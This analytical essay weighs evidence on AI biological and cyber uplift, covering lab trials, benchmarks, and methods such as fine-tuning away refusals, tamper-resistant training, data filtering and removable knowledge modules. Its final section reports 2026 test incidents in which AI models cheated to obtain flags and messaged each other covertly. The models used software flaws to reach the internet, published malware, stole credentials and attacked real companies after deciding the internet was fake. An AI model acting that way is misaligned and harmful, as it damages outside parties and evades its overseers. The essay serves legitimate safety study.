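The earliest studies tested whether a model could help someone plan a biological attack. In 2023, Gopal and colleagues gave hackathon participants Meta's original Llama 2 and a copy they had fine-tuned to stop refusing. The original usually refused plainly malicious requests, while the altered copy gave some participants nearly all the key information they needed to obtain a dangerous virus. The study showed how little refusals protect an open model. But it had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it could not show how much the model added to what was already online.

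The research institute RAND did include such a group in a 2024 study, which randomly assigned 15 teams to plan an attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. But with so few teams, RAND could have detected only a large effect, and the models it tested dated from the summer of 2023. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest.

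Gupta and colleagues, a team from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran a much larger planning study on an unreleased model. Of their 527 participants, 139 worked on biological scenarios. These participants had taken at least one relevant college-level course but had not finished a biology degree. Forty-five used only a search engine, 49 had the model from the start, and another 45 wrote a plan with a search engine on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

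The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if the improvement was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. The model met this standard for radiological weapons but not for biological weapons, where it helped least. Experts nevertheless rated its instruction as good as an expert teacher's in 19% of the biology cases.

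This is decent evidence that the model did not transform novices' plans, but it does not rule out a smaller improvement, which would have failed the test. Since nobody is allowed to carry out such plans, the experts' grades are informed guesses about what would have happened.

### What test scores measure

A knowledge test questions the model directly. The best known in this field is the 2025 Virology Capabilities Test, from the biological-risk non-profit SecureBio and its partners. It asks about practical problems in virology laboratories and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. In its usual format, each question has four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialities.

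A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but a novice may not know what to ask it or when to doubt the answer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied this by having 57 novices work on eight sets of biology problems with or without AI models. The novices had up to 13 hours for some of the problems. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with models outscored experts working without AI.

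The models on their own often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting as much from the models as they could have. Nearly 90% of participants also said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Most of these models were closed, which is a reason not to assume that closed release keeps biological knowledge out of reach. But every task was done on a computer, so the results don't show whether participants could do the lab work, such as growing cells without contaminating them.

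### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Most tests examine a model as its developer released it, but an attacker with the weights can change it first. OpenAI tried to account for this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as they could make it. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not have built such a model from scratch.

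They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate to nearly zero without harming its general abilities. Then they trained it further on biology, partly with material from experts, and taught it to use a web browser better. They kept the altered weights private.

The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal biology tests and did worse on the rest. It was well below human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four SecureBio tests, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached "High" capability. OpenAI defines "High" as giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get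 elsewhere.

OpenAI was judging a model it wanted to publish, but its method was stricter than counting refusals. The comparison with other open models was, if anything, unfair to gpt-oss, because Wallace and colleagues did not maliciously fine-tune DeepSeek's and other rivals' models, and so probably overstated how far gpt-oss was ahead.

One weakness of the study is that it used o3 as the main closed model for comparison, when OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as having High capability in biology. The study therefore placed gpt-oss below a threshold that OpenAI's closed products had already crossed and that other companies' open models were likely to approach soon.

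### Open models in 2026

By November 2026, open models were scoring well above human experts on knowledge tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open models, including Beam, the US company's first release. The table shows the highest score on each of four tests. The expert scores are approximate comparisons, since on most of these tests each expert answered only questions from their own field.

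| Test | Questions | Human experts | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | Kimi K3, 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | Kimi K3, 47.9% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (text questions only) | 107 | 21.1% | GLM-5.2, 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | Beam, 61% |

The weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3% on the Human Pathogen test, far above the experts' 31%. GLM-5.2 came second on that test with 60.7%. Developers of closed models can therefore no longer withhold this kind of expert knowledge.

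Most of the models also answered requests they should have refused. Reflection AI gave each model 398 high-risk biology requests. Three models, including Beam and gpt-oss, refused more than 60%, and the other ten refused 35.9% or fewer. Reflection AI tested the models as published, before anyone had tried to remove their refusals.

Reflection AI then ran a small trial in which twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The average score was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one person with a score of 56 accounted for about 85% of the Kimi group's total.

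The trial can't support Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model offers novices material uplift. It had no group without a model, so it could not measure uplift, and it was too small to rule much out. The one high score also deserves more attention than an outlier usually gets, because if a single capable attacker is enough to cause serious harm, the best result in the group may matter more than the average.

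The company also judged that Beam adds no material risk compared with other open models. That is probably right, since Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 were already available and scored about as well or better on most of these tests. The judgment is also an example of the moving baseline that Bengio and colleagues warned about, because Reflection AI compared Beam with much stronger models than the mid-2025 open models that OpenAI compared with gpt-oss.

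### Novices in a real laboratory

The most direct way to measure practical uplift is to test people in a laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit, ran the largest such trial in the summer of 2025. Luca Righetti, whose estimate of epidemic risk appears above, was one of its senior researchers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Over eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked without instruction on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.

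The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group each participant was in.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. More of the AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. AI users also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked at higher rates than the others. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

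Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the main comparison is weak. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't triple success, but it was too small to show whether they gave a useful benefit or none.

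The result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off at 40%.

A laboratory trial measures what people can do, not how many would try to do harm, so estimating the danger to the public from its results requires judgement. Parry and colleagues also asked their forecasters for the chance that people would cause a very large outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the trial's results. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, they gave a median of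 0.7%. They expected a fivefold gain in the laboratory to only roughly double the danger, presumably because an attacker would still face other obstacles.

### Was it the hands or the advice?

Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the novices' conversations and notebooks to find out whether they had failed because they were clumsy or because the models misled them. Better models would help only a little with clumsiness, but if misleading advice was the cause, novices using the next generation of models might succeed.

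*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that many people in the AI group who requested the right materials for the DNA task also requested wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the group as requesting the right materials. Only 12 completed the task, so practical skill seemed to be the obstacle. But only 29 people had made a final attempt that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

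The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The trial is therefore less reassuring than many people thought, but it still offers some reassurance, because some participants who chose the wrong materials might have failed at the lab work anyway, and only four of the 12 who got through this task completed all three tasks. The forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, but they made that forecast before the reanalysis.

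Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They say a beginner can learn to handle basic equipment in days or weeks, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

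Active Site's results partly support this. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be difficult. But more than 90% of both groups, with and without AI, failed to complete the whole sequence in eight weeks, even with a stocked laboratory. A patient attacker would have more time but would also have to find a laboratory.

### Which barriers are left?

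People who doubt that AI has changed much point to the need for materials and practical skill, and to the screening of DNA orders. The trials provide the least evidence about materials. Active Site supplied the equipment and reagents, so its participants never had to buy them without attracting attention. Amodei expects widely available materials to be enough, while Righetti's estimate allows for practical obstacles that stop people who have the necessary skill. Better knowledge tests won't resolve this important disagreement.

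A lack of practical skill is a real barrier for complete beginners, but a trial that finds little uplift among them leaves out the group that may matter most, people with some university training in biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity (2026)*, a review of the field, suggests that these people may gain more from AI than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. There are fewer of them, but they start much closer to success. Righetti also assumed that trained biologists are more likely than others to make an attempt.

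Screening DNA orders and the customers who place them works the same way whether the customer learned from a textbook, a closed model or an open one. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of defence.

The weakness of DNA screening is that not all suppliers do it, and an attacker needs only one that doesn't. The physician Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points to gaps in DNA screening and in US federal rules on risky research. AI may also make screening harder. Reflection AI tested whether 13 models could get simulated orders past screening software. The best, Kimi K3, earned 46.2% of the available marks on average. The test had only ten cases, other AI models did the grading and nobody placed a real order, so commercial screening may hold up much better. The result is still a reason to strengthen screening before relying on it.

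Gounder also describes five cases, reported by Anthropic in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. The cases show that trained people use AI models for risky biological research, but they don't prove that anyone wanted a weapon, because much research of that kind also has peaceful purposes. Anthropic blocked the conversations, which it could do because it runs Claude on its own service.

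Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices. James Zhang, who proposed the attacker profiles described earlier, notes that by February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Because the model is closed, Anthropic can tighten Claude's safeguards later if the evidence gets worse, whereas any protection in an open model has to withstand users' attempts to remove it.

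## Can an open-weight model be made hard to misuse?

If a developer could publish a model that was good at everything except helping with attacks, the two sides would have much less to argue about. People could still download, study and adapt the model, but an attacker would gain little from it. Missing context would also stop being a problem, since the model would contain no dangerous information.

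Trained refusals cannot make an open-weight model hard to misuse, because anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the MIT researcher Stephen Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face in late 2025 whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. Developers can try to make refusals harder to remove or to keep dangerous knowledge out of the published weights.

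### Training a model to resist tampering

Fine-tuning proceeds in steps, each of which adjusts the model's weights slightly based on a small batch of examples. Researchers often measure a safeguard's strength by the number of hostile fine-tuning steps needed to defeat it.

In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates the attacker before release. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents a method called PATCHER, which alternates between two stages. In the attack stage, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples and records how much each weight has changed. This set of changes is the attack vector. In the defence stage, the developer trains the model to give safe answers even when the attack vector is added to its weights. If θ stands for the weights and δ for the attack vector, the defence stage tries to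 minimise

α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ)

Here L measures how far the model's answers are from a set of safe ones. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the attacked version counts compared with the normal one. A comparable earlier method simulated a new attack for every round of defence, which took so much computing power that the attacks had to be short. PATCHER reuses each attack vector many times, so it can simulate longer and more realistic attacks.

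PATCHER's results depend heavily on which harmful examples the attacker uses for fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on one set, a small Qwen model with the defence complied with 18.2% of the harmful requests in one test, compared with 56% without the defence. With another set, the figures were 71.4% and 76.1%. The paper's headline reductions of 53% to 68% all come from the first set. A real attacker would choose whichever examples worked best, so the second result is the better guide to how much protection the defence offers.

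To find the worst case, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models in *TamperBench*, with 40 settings for each combination. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened. Every model, including those five, lost its refusals under at least one kind of tampering while keeping at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability. The 90% condition matters because some tampered models answered everything but were too incompetent to help anyone.

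The test did not include PATCHER, which might do better. But earlier defences also looked strong when their inventors tested them. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, papers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers found the best defences lasted several hundred.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) argues that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them burdensome. That would deter some people, but one skilled person can remove the safeguards and share the modified model with everyone else, so making removal ten times harder may do little to reduce the number of people with an unrestricted model.

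### Leaving the knowledge out

Removing refusals from a model is less useful if the model never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data from which they had removed text about biology that people could misuse.

Their filter had two stages. A simple program first searched every document for listed words, such as "pathogen". About 92% of documents contained too few of these words to need checking and went straight into the training data. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, could then check the rest and reject those that were really about the unwanted subject. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage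 and discarded everything the word search had flagged, about 8% of the documents.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The original multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always picking the longest of the four answers would get 46% right. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also used a version that did not show the choices together. On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On general knowledge, they did as well as the unfiltered model.

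The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards had lasted. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of harmful material. Filtering therefore has a practical advantage, because honest users often fine-tune models and can disable other safeguards by accident.

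The 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could easily run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing time. The research dataset they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous one would need scarcer expertise. The difficulty of making such a dataset might stop a lone amateur, but probably not a state weapons programme.

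An attacker can also give the model the missing documents to read. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but none of the defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that somebody who can find the right documents could read them, so the model adds little. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a novice who has a stack of technical papers and cannot tell which one applies, because a capable model could explain them and point out mistakes.

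The researchers also tried to teach the models false biology by having another AI rewrite the scientific texts with errors in them and adding these to the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and often increased the filtered models' scores on the real questions. The researchers suspect that even the false texts made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

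### Why facts are easier to remove than skills

Filtering training data has worked less well against bad behaviour than against biological knowledge. Two other research groups removed toxic and other harmful text and found the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request, so it can pick up this behaviour from all sorts of text. It may even need examples of bad behaviour in order to avoid it. A technical fact about a virus, by contrast, appears in only a small share of documents, and a model not trained on those documents is unlikely to work the fact out.

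This explanation is still a hypothesis, and filtering has a mixed record even with facts. Casper and colleagues report that filtering out an entire scientific field seems to have a lasting effect, whereas filtering out a niche topic does not, and that OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss was ineffective. If only broad filters work, honest users lose a lot too. A vaccine researcher, for example, would get a model that knew little virology. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) explores a more precise approach, which removes individual words or word fragments instead of whole documents. Removing whole documents wastes good data, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful texts.

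Hacking is harder to filter out than virology because it draws on so much ordinary programming. Somebody who writes an exploit has to read unfamiliar code, guess how it will behave, test the guess and try again, just as a programmer does when fixing bugs.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot AI's account of training the model of that name. Moonshot noticed that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws as its later training continued. It traced this to security material in the general training text and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish and kept the general programming tasks.

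Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model received the source code, a compiled copy of the program and a short hint. It had three attempts to gain the ability to run any code on the target. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores, which come from Moonshot's own test.

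| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as published, with security data removed | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The unfiltered version had gained about 57 percentage points over K3. Filtering took away less than ten of them, or about a sixth, which doubled the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%. Most of the improvement in hacking apparently came with the general improvement in programming. The published model was still excellent at programming, scoring within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents, and this is probably why it was still good at hacking.

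Moonshot started from K3 and filtered only the later stages of training, so the comparison is only a partial test of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data from the start of training. A model that had never seen any security material might be worse at hacking, but it might also write less secure code and be less useful to defenders.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports an outside test of the capabilities that remained in the published model. It matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. No open model had reached that level before. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

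According to Maier, Moonshot wanted to avoid advancing the frontier of hacking ability with an open release, and it said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. AISI's result is consistent with that claim. Moonshot's promise covers only marginal risk, the risk added by the release, and does not require the model to be harmless. It allows open models to become more dangerous as fast as closed ones do, a few months later.

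### Putting risky knowledge in a removable part

Training on filtered data produces one model with a fixed set of abilities. A developer that wants a version with virology for vetted laboratories and a version without it for everyone else has to train two models, which is extremely expensive at the largest sizes. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get both versions from one training run. The company AE Studio did the research in collaboration with Anthropic.

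A method called GRAM adds a small group of artificial neurons to every layer of the model for each risky subject. The groups for one subject form a module. When the model processes ordinary text during training, it learns in the usual way. When it processes a virology paper, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next word, but training changes mostly or only the module. Virology knowledge therefore collects there instead of spreading through the whole model. The developer can delete the module before publishing the weights and keep a complete copy for trusted users.

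The researchers first tried this on a tiny model trained on children's stories, and could make it forget a topic such as aliens. They then trained a model with 800 million weights on general text and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a type of specialist code. Each subject had a module that could be kept or deleted, so one training run gave 16 possible versions. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training the model on that subject. Hostile fine-tuning recovered little of the deleted ability, but it restored most of what an "unlearning" method had tried to remove from a finished model.

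GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers removed the labels from half the training data. Filtering leaves an unlabelled virology paper in the general data, where the whole model learns from it. GRAM keeps all the modules active for unlabelled text, and the virology module tends to do most of the learning from such a paper. This could be a large advantage, because real training data contains many unlabelled or mislabelled documents.

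The results held for models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out a real task. They have not yet worked out how to train such a model to follow instructions. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so. It adds that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate the two. Moonshot's experience suggests that hacking may be one of these abilities.

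Removing a module does not stop the model from learning the subject again. As an alternative, Roland and colleagues trained a filtered model and then added each subject with a small set of extra weights. This worked about as well as GRAM in most of their tests. That is convenient for developers, but it means an outsider with enough good text could also teach a filtered model the missing subject. If somebody leaked the deleted module, people could put it back into the published model without any training.

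In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei mentioned this research as a possible way to make open models safer, but it is still at an early stage.

### Are closed models better protected?

The developer of a closed model can use all of these techniques and add others that users cannot switch off. It can also correct mistakes after release. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and which OpenAI could not have recalled.

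Closed safeguards also fail. Anthropic acknowledges that a determined attacker may still get past its models' trained refusals and the programs that screen requests and answers. Researchers have also weakened closed models' safeguards through the fine-tuning services that some developers sell. But these failures are easier to contain, because a closed developer that discovers a new trick can block it for all users, while the simple tricks that usually defeated GLM-5.3 will keep working on every downloaded copy.

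Safeguards strict enough to stop most attackers from misusing a closed model will also block some vaccine researchers and security engineers, as Hugging Face found when closed models refused to help it investigate an intrusion. The usual remedy is to give vetted customers a less restricted model, but Roland and colleagues point out that this typically gives a customer everything the model can do or nothing extra, even though a virologist doesn't need help with hacking. Removable modules would allow finer distinctions. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a closed developer could also filter its model's training data and let only trusted users connect the model to a library of the removed documents. Both approaches depend on somebody controlling access, so they would improve closed services more than open models.

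### Old weights and new techniques

A developer that publishes weights has to protect them against techniques that nobody has invented yet. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a clear example, as GLM-5.3 was. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with substantially more computing power spent on the later stages of training, so Moonshot got the whole gain in hacking ability by further training a model that anyone could already download. Most attackers could not afford that training, but Moonshot published the result, so they didn't need to.

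Filtering should hold up better than refusals as techniques improve, because more training can bring out an ability already in the weights but cannot recover a fact that was never there. But models can sometimes infer facts from scattered hints, and Casper and colleagues say no theory yet predicts when they will. They also do not know whether larger models, which may learn more from fewer examples, will need stricter filters. A developer may not discover that its filter was too weak until the end of a long training run, when the only thorough remedy is to start again.

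Filtering also does nothing about the models that people have already downloaded. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 score far above human experts on tests of virology knowledge, and anyone who wants that knowledge can keep using them. Filtering a newer model therefore reduces the danger only to the extent that an unfiltered version would have been more useful to attackers than these older models. The benefit grows as models improve, but only if every developer near the frontier filters, because one capable unfiltered release would give attackers what the others had removed. Most leading developers already do some basic filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. But O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the developers that mentioned filtering had published precise details of what they removed or how they checked that it worked.

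## What harm can happen when nobody means harm?

In July 2026, Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to investigate an intrusion. The intruders were AI models that OpenAI was testing. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI took more than a week to realise that they had done so. Within two months of OpenAI's admission, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had also broken into outside organisations during tests.

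These cases are the best evidence so far for the complaint that the "bad actors" framing is too narrow. It leaves out models that go beyond what their users wanted, careless people who mean well, and competition that pushes everyone towards risks none of them would choose.

### What happened in the tests

Developers often measure a model's hacking ability by giving it a fictional target and asking it to retrieve hidden text, called a flag. They switch off the usual safeguards and rely on a sandbox, a sealed-off computer system, to keep the exercise off the internet.

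The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that many copies were working on separate tasks, some of which no OpenAI model had solved before. The copies were supposed to work alone, but they found a way to leave one another messages. They also used previously unknown software flaws to reach the internet, and then looked for the answers to their test on other companies' machines. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the copies ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

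The attack did not improve their scores. Most of the copies already had the right flag, which they had found by cheating. Some had read online that the grading program would also check how they got the flag, but OpenAI's version did not check this.

Some copies wrote that their actions were probably wrong. One described using a leaked password on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and considered going ahead anyway. Another hesitated until a different copy posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Others called the attack unethical and refused to take part. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and concluded that the models had been misaligned and that it had failed to apply its own safeguards to the test.

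Anthropic then searched its own test records and found three similar cases, followed by a fourth in August. Its models had been told that they had no internet access, but they did not have to break out to get it, because a mistake in the setup had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the outside company that built the tests knew about the mistake.

In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise, so it downloaded the company's user data and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used stolen login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. It had written early on that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet,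 but then decided that the internet it could see was fake, partly because the year on the machines was 2026. In a third case, an unreleased research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it realised that the target was real. In the fourth, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after trying and failing to abandon its task.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 test with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now blamed recklessness and "biased reasoning", a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let the model continue.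 It also admitted that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an outside organisation after a similar setup mistake (Reuters, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems but reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Not every case involved a mistaken connection. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test by AISI in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

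### When a model goes beyond what anyone asked

In 2025, Google DeepMind's safety researchers grouped AI risks by cause, since different causes need different remedies. *Risk Areas*, a summary of their report, lists four groups.

| Risk area | What drives it | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user wants to cause harm | Restricting access, monitoring use, blocking harmful requests |
| Misalignment | The model does something it knows the developer did not intend | Better training and oversight, monitoring, limits on what the model can reach |
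| Mistakes | The model causes harm without realising it | Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and backup systems |
| Structural risks | Incentives and interactions among many parties, with no single one at fault | Action by society, not only by developers |

Whether an attack counts as misalignment or a mistake depends on what the model knew, which is hard to establish. Opus 4.7 assumed that its target was part of the exercise, so by this definition its attack was a mistake. The copy of OpenAI's model that called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" was closer to misalignment. The Mythos 5 attack looked like a mistake in Anthropic's July account and like misalignment in its September account, although the facts of the attack were the same.

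The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 test with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so clearer instructions might have prevented that attack. Mythos 5 carried on despite fairly strong clues, which suggests that better instructions would not have been enough and that the model needed different training.

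Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI, would drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment. In a talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, he argues that as AI systems become agents, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to do something harmful by itself. After that first instruction, the attack looks much like one in which the AI chose the harmful goal. The defences also overlap, since developers need to monitor behaviour in either case. Detecting an AI that conceals its aims resembles detecting a back door planted in a model, because both involve a sudden change in behaviour on certain inputs.

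Anthropic's findings support his view of the defences. The filters that stop customers from using Claude for hacking would have blocked all three attacks that Anthropic studied closely, although no customer was involved. One of the company's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it also treated the model's insistence that everything was simulated as true. Human attackers use a similar trick when they tell a model that a real attack is an authorised exercise.

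Ngo suggests talking instead about "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AIs that try to gain power illegitimately. He thinks the size of the group matters more than whether a person or an AI is in charge. People who fear terrorists worry about AI spreading too widely, while people who fear governments and large companies worry about too few people controlling it.

The phrase "bad actors with AI" doesn't fit the 2026 incidents well. OpenAI's models did collect passwords and access for one another, but OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on solving their test, and the Claude models worked alone on the exercises Anthropic had set them. On the human side, each incident involved a company running a test badly.

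The distinction between misuse and misalignment also matters more for open-weight models than Ngo's argument suggests. A fraudster who downloads a model can switch off any monitor that comes with it, whereas an honest company has good reason to leave it on. The monitor might therefore be useless against misuse but still prevent a good deal of harm from misalignment.

### Is a careless developer a bad actor?

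In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, David Krueger (2023) objects to dividing AI disasters into accidents and misuse. He argues that "accident" excuses developers who should have seen the disaster coming, while "misuse" suggests a supervillain. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, he writes, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of catastrophe for a large personal benefit. He considers most of the risk of an AI catastrophe structural, like climate change.

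Several researchers replied that people blame one another for accidents all the time. John Wentworth associated the word "accident" with obvious risks that nobody had dealt with, which he took to be the usual cause of industrial accidents. Rohin Shah's example was the 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents and still blame on Boeing. He thought "structural" was the word that suggested no particular person or organisation had done wrong. Krueger called this a good point. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep some term for a catastrophe that the AI's makers did not want, because newcomers often assume that an AI catastrophe must involve somebody who wants one.

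Part of this dispute is about a word's connotations, but Krueger is right that people can be to blame for harm they didn't intend. Criminal lawyers commonly distinguish four states of mind. A person may want a harm to happen, know that it will happen, knowingly take an unjustified risk of it (recklessness), or overlook a risk that they should have noticed (negligence). Nothing published about the 2026 incidents suggests that anyone at the four companies wanted the break-ins or knew they would happen, so the remaining possibilities are recklessness and negligence.

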